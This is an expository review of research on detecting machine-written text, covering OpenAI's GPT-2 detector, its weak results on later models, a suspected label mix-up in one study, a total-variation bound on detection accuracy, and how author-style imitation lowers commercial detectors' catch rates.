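An adversary also has to fool human readers, who more easily spot text generated with settings that help it evade detectors. In Ippolito and colleagues' experiment, BERT detected Top-K text with 88% accuracy, nucleus text with 81% and untruncated text with 79%, whereas university students were least accurate on Top-K text.

BERT detected Top-K text with more than 80% accuracy from samples of just 16 tokens, partly because of a shortcut. Without a prompt, Top-K sampling always begins with one of the same 40 tokens, so the opening helps identify the text as generated. On two-token texts, accuracy was about 90% without a prompt and about 65% when each sample began with one token of human text. At 192 tokens, accuracy was still six points lower with the prompt. If OpenAI generated its Top-K samples without prompts, the 99% scores in its grid may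 be partly due to the same shortcut.

The students paid attention to meaning and caught samples that drifted off topic or contained falsehoods, such as one that made Atlanta the information hub of "the nation's capital". They also wrongly flagged human texts that contained leftover web page formatting. Two students judging the same text agreed only 59% of the time. The best students reached 85% accuracy or more, while untrained crowd workers did no better than chance, so the value of OpenAI's advice to add human judgment depends heavily on who is judging.

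Ippolito and colleagues expected nucleus sampling to show the same statistical imbalance as Top-K sampling if users lowered P to get more fluent text. Some systems already used values of P as low as 0.5.

### Training on a mixture

OpenAI reported that detection became more reliable when the detector was trained on text from a range of sampling methods. Solaiman and colleagues add that this mixed training also helped with output from fine-tuned models, such as the Amazon reviews, but they give no figures for either claim. Both claims matter for the released detectors because OpenAI trained them on such a mixture.

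Later experiments partly support the first claim. Ippolito and colleagues trained BERT on equal shares of their three kinds of text. It scored 88.7% on Top-K, 74.2% on nucleus and 72.2% on untruncated text, an average of 78.4%. Training on nucleus text alone gave an average of 79.6%, so training on the mixture worked much better than training on Top-K or untruncated text alone, but no better than training on nucleus text alone. Dubois and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing, perhaps because they covered more settings. Their mixed detector reached at least 95% on all 37 settings, including high temperatures and penalties for repeating words, where many detectors trained on a single setting failed. When they mixed only the settings whose output had the most human-like vocabulary, accuracy fell to 80% at temperature 1.3, which was not in the mixture.

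Dubois and colleagues then replaced the BBC news articles in the test with news from other sources, and the mixed detector's accuracy fell to 72% on average. If the machine-written half of the test stayed the same and the detector still caught more than 90% of it, the detector must have wrongly flagged about half of the new human articles. The researchers concluded that the detector had mostly overfitted the human texts in its training data. OpenAI's 144 tests could not have revealed this problem, because all their human texts came from WebText.

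### GPT-2 text on other subjects

An outside test of the released detector gave little support to the claim about fine-tuned models. Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews and had it generate 20 fake reviews from each of 1,000 real ones per site. They measured the detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it misses machine texts as often as it wrongly flags human ones. The rate was 20.9% on Amazon and 25.8% on Yelp, equivalent to accuracies of about 79% and 74%.

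In OpenAI's grid, text from this smallest model was the easiest to detect. The reviews averaged 94 words, a length at which the detector was more than 90% accurate in OpenAI's own tests, so length probably explains only part of the drop. The equal error rate also makes the detector look better than it would in practice, because finding the right threshold requires knowing which reviews are fake. Mixed training may well have improved the detector, but it still scored far below 95% on reviews.

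OpenAI also arranged for the University of Texas at Austin to study how well detection works after fine-tuning on specialised subjects. A 2022 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues, most of them at that university, probably grew out of this partnership. OpenAI thanks one of them, Ravi Srinivasan, in its report, although the paper does not mention the arrangement. They trained their own RoBERTa detectors rather than testing OpenAI's.

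In one study's scenario, an adversary fine-tunes the 355M GPT-2 on scientific abstracts, mostly biomedical. The defender cannot use that model, so they fine-tune another GPT-2 on a different collection of abstracts and train RoBERTa-large on its output. This detector reached at most 67% accuracy on the adversary's abstracts, even when the defender's abstracts were also biomedical. Further training on just 100 labelled abstracts from the adversary's side raised the best result to 89%. When the defender started with physics abstracts, the best result with 100 labels was 84%, using 1,000 physics examples. Using 10,000 physics examples lowered accuracy to 62%, so more training data from the wrong subject made the detector worse.

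The two sides in these tests differed in more than subject. The defender's model sampled at temperature 0.8 and the adversary's at 1.0, and the human abstracts came from different collections. A second experiment suggests that the collections mattered more than the temperatures. Rodriguez and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on separate sets of biomedical papers from a single collection and tested the detector on paragraphs. It reached 93% without any labelled examples from the adversary, apparently with the same difference in temperature.

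## How the detector and OpenAI's forecast fared on later models

OpenAI trained its detector only on GPT-2 text, and most machine-written text soon came from other models. If the detector fails on text from those models, that alone does not confirm OpenAI's forecast that detection in general would become harder, because other detectors may recognise the same text easily.

### The detector on newer models

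Dugan and colleagues ran both sets of OpenAI's weights on text from ten models besides GPT-2, again setting the threshold so that each detector wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught.

| Generator | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 84.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3 | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| ChatGPT | 65.4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 2 70B (chat) | 68.7% | 56.7% |
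| GPT-4 | 42.4% | 33.8% |

The large detector was clearly better on GPT-2 but worse than the base one on eight of the ten other models, probably because it had learned more of GPT-2's quirks. These results are averages, and in some cases detection was little better than chance. On news articles, the base detector caught every text that GPT-2 generated with greedy decoding, but only 6.7% of those that GPT-4 generated with random sampling, compared with the 5% that flagging texts at random would have caught.

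The detector did worse in later tests. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) used *DetectZoo*, a toolkit that runs 61 detectors through a common interface, to measure AUROC on BBC news articles and on stories from a Reddit writing forum.

| Generator | Base, news | Base, stories | Large, news | Large, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
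| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give human texts higher "machine" scores than machine texts, as the large detector did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 also came out in 2024, yet the base detector recognised its text almost perfectly, so a model's age alone does not determine whether the detector works. Results also depend on how the test is built. In another of the toolkit's tests, the base detector reached 0.92 on news articles by ChatGPT, compared with the 0.62 for GPT-3.5, the model that originally powered ChatGPT.

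Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the base detector on text from more recent models. They collected 1,992 human passages, all written before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.40, on news articles by Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.78, on Amazon reviews by Claude Opus 4. It was below 0.5 in seven of the 24 combinations of genre and model.

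### A possible mix-up of labels

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector in this study flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written and missed fewer than 2% of the AI ones. The 95% figure looks odd because Dugan and colleagues had measured an average false positive rate of 6.59% for the same weights at the same threshold. Their human texts were different but also included news, books and reviews, so the choice of texts is unlikely to explain a gap of 88 points.

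The figures would make sense if Jabarian and Imas had read the scores backwards. The configuration file that Hugging Face distributes with the weights labels the first of the detector's two probabilities "Fake" (machine) and the second "Real" (human). Programmers often put the class they are looking for second, so someone could easily mistake the second probability for the AI score. At least one user, WYHu, was unsure what the labels meant and asked Hugging Face, in *what does each LABEL represents?*, whether "Real" meant that GPT-2 had generated the text.

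Subtracting every score from 1 shows what the results would be if the labels were swapped.

| Measure | As published | If the labels were swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 95% | 5% |
| AI passages flagged | 98.2–99.5% | 0.5–1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.40–0.78 | 0.22–0.60 |
| Accuracy on a half-and-half test | about 52% | about 48% |

A false positive rate of 5% would be close to what Dugan and colleagues found. However, Jabarian and Imas state in an appendix that they kept the probability "of the AI class", and their AUROC figures fit the published reading somewhat better. Most of these figures are above 0.5, as they are for the base detector in *DetectZoo*, and a swap would put most of them below. AUROC varies a great deal with the generator and the prompt, though, while the false positive rate depends only on the human texts and the threshold. A swap therefore seems more likely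 than not, but settling the question would require the code Jabarian and Imas used to score the passages.

Under either reading, the detector cannot reliably distinguish human from AI text, because it gives nearly every passage the same label. It would flag almost all human text as AI with the published labels, or miss almost all AI text with the labels swapped. Adjusting the threshold does not solve the problem. When Jabarian and Imas limited false positives to 5%, the detector caught only 2% to 3% of the AI passages, fewer than random flagging would.

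These results support the warning on Hugging Face's page against using the detector to accuse students of using ChatGPT. Even in the relatively favourable test by Dugan and colleagues, the base version missed about a third of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged one human text in twenty.

OpenAI released a new classifier in January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT. In its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, OpenAI reported that the classifier labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human-written texts "likely AI-written" on a deliberately difficult set of English texts. Those rates would give an accuracy of 58.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

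### OpenAI's forecast and the limit argument

OpenAI forecast that detection would become harder as models grew, based on the fall in accuracy across the four sizes of GPT-2. Hugging Face's page repeats this forecast.

Behind the forecast stood the more general argument with which Solaiman and colleagues had recommended metadata, that perfect imitation would leave content analysis nothing to find. Probability theory makes this limit exact. Let H(x) be the probability that a human text in some test is x, and M(x) the probability that a machine text is x. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

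TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both. It also equals the largest possible gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that fall in any one set. A detector picks out such a set, namely the texts it flags, so its detection rate minus its false positive rate cannot be greater than TV. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, it follows that

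best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

A detector reaches this limit by flagging every text that a machine is more likely to write than a human is. If TV is 0, every method has an accuracy of 50%. An accuracy of 95% requires a TV of at least 0.90, so GPT-2's samples were still very far from WebText documents on OpenAI's test.

Small differences add up in longer texts, as the five-word example from the beginning shows. Suppose people choose each word with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, while a machine using Top-K sampling with K = 2 picks only the first two. For a single word, TV is 0.20 and the best possible accuracy is 60%. If each word is chosen independently, a human text of n words contains none of the last three words with probability 0.8ⁿ, so TV is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. For ten words, TV is 0.89 and the best possible accuracy is about 95%. A generator therefore has to imitate people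 very closely before its longer texts become hard to detect, and a bound for one length of text does not apply to another.

By the same formula, high accuracy proves that the two distributions differ, but low accuracy may only mean that the detector is poor. In the study by Jabarian and Imas, OpenAI's detector, which was trained on GPT-2, flagged AI and human passages at rates less than five percentage points apart at a threshold of 0.5. On the same passages, the commercial detector Pangram flagged no human text and missed only 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI texts. TV was therefore at least 0.97 for each of the four generators, so OpenAI's detector did poorly on text that was easy to tell from human writing.

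### Why detection did not simply get harder

Several detectors do better on later models than on GPT-2. In tests by Dugan and colleagues, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 38.8% of GPT-2's texts and 97.1% of GPT-4's. Its developers may well have concentrated on recent chat models, but Binoculars, which compares how two existing language models score a text and needs no training on examples of machine writing, also did better on later models. It caught 68.9% of GPT-2's texts, 91.9% of GPT-4's and 99.6% of ChatGPT's.

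Part of the reason seems to be that companies train chat models further after they have learned to imitate text. Dugan and colleagues compared some models with and without this extra training. Binoculars caught 62.3% of the texts from the original Mistral 7B and 91.7% of those from its chat version, which is the same size. The chat version's text was also much more predictable, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing among at each step. Measured with Llama 7B, average perplexity was 9.1 for human text, 7.7 for text from the original Mistral, 4.3 for text from its chat version and 3.4 for text from ChatGPT.

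OpenAI based its forecast on models trained only to continue web text. Larger models of this kind plausibly imitate that text more closely. Chat training instead moves models towards a style that users like but people don't write in. The forecast could still hold for larger models without chat training, but few people now use those for writing.

Detectors have also improved. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models as detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and academic writing. Each model was given one text and asked who had written it, without web access or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, which was trained for the task, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Carbon wrongly flagged one, or about 0.01%,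 and Pangram none. At these rates, nearly all flags would be right even if only one text in a hundred were machine-written, a situation in which the 95% accuracy OpenAI reported was not high enough.

One of the paper's 12 authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, had already found similarly low error rates for an earlier version of Pangram. With so few errors, the false positive rate is uncertain. A detector that wrongly flags three human texts in 10,000 would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of 9,687 such texts. Desai and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors on so few mistakes.

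Some of these public datasets could have been in the language models' training data, so Desai and colleagues also tested 200 stories from after the detectors' training cutoffs. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. The 97% applies to texts that a model wrote from beginning to end. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose, the best general-purpose models classified the prose as AI-written only 77% to 81% of the time, in a smaller sample. Some of these texts had been edited very lightly, with a median of 2% of words changed in the lightest version of one dataset, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them.

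General-purpose models quickly became good at judging who had written a text. In the smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged who had written the prose with 55% accuracy, GPT-5.2 (2025) with 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) with 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy at judging both prose and ideas correlated at 0.94 with a general index of capability. OpenAI's forecast addressed how growth affects the generator, but the same growth has also produced better detectors, which have so far stayed ahead on plainly prompted text.

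### Text written to imitate an author

Detectors do less well when a model tries to write like a particular person. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human texts were 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. For the imitations, Epoch AI showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by one author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The same model then wrote on the same topic from a prompt of a few words. This gave 297 imitations and 297 passages from short prompts.

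| Detector | Human texts flagged | Plain AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

All three detectors had the most trouble with scientific writing. When Gemini imitated an author, Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages but only one of 33 fiction passages. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, which may leave authors and models less room for a style of their own. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

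On a test with equal numbers of human texts and imitations, Pangram's accuracy would be about 95%, the same as OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-2. But all of Pangram's errors were imitations it failed to flag, so its flags are far more reliable than those of a detector with the same accuracy and a 5% false positive rate.

Neither of these 2026 results refutes the limit argument, which concerns only what would follow if machine text matched human text. Desai and colleagues' results show that the texts they tested do not meet this condition, since the TV between human and machine text must be about 0.97 or more. Companies do not train chat models to match human writing as a whole, and the models' styles remain distinct even from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

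Epoch AI's results fit the argument, since asking for closer imitation made detection harder, but they do not show that the limit is near. The 16 scientific passages that Pangram missed may still contain differences that a better detector would find, just as Pangram found differences that OpenAI's detector could not.
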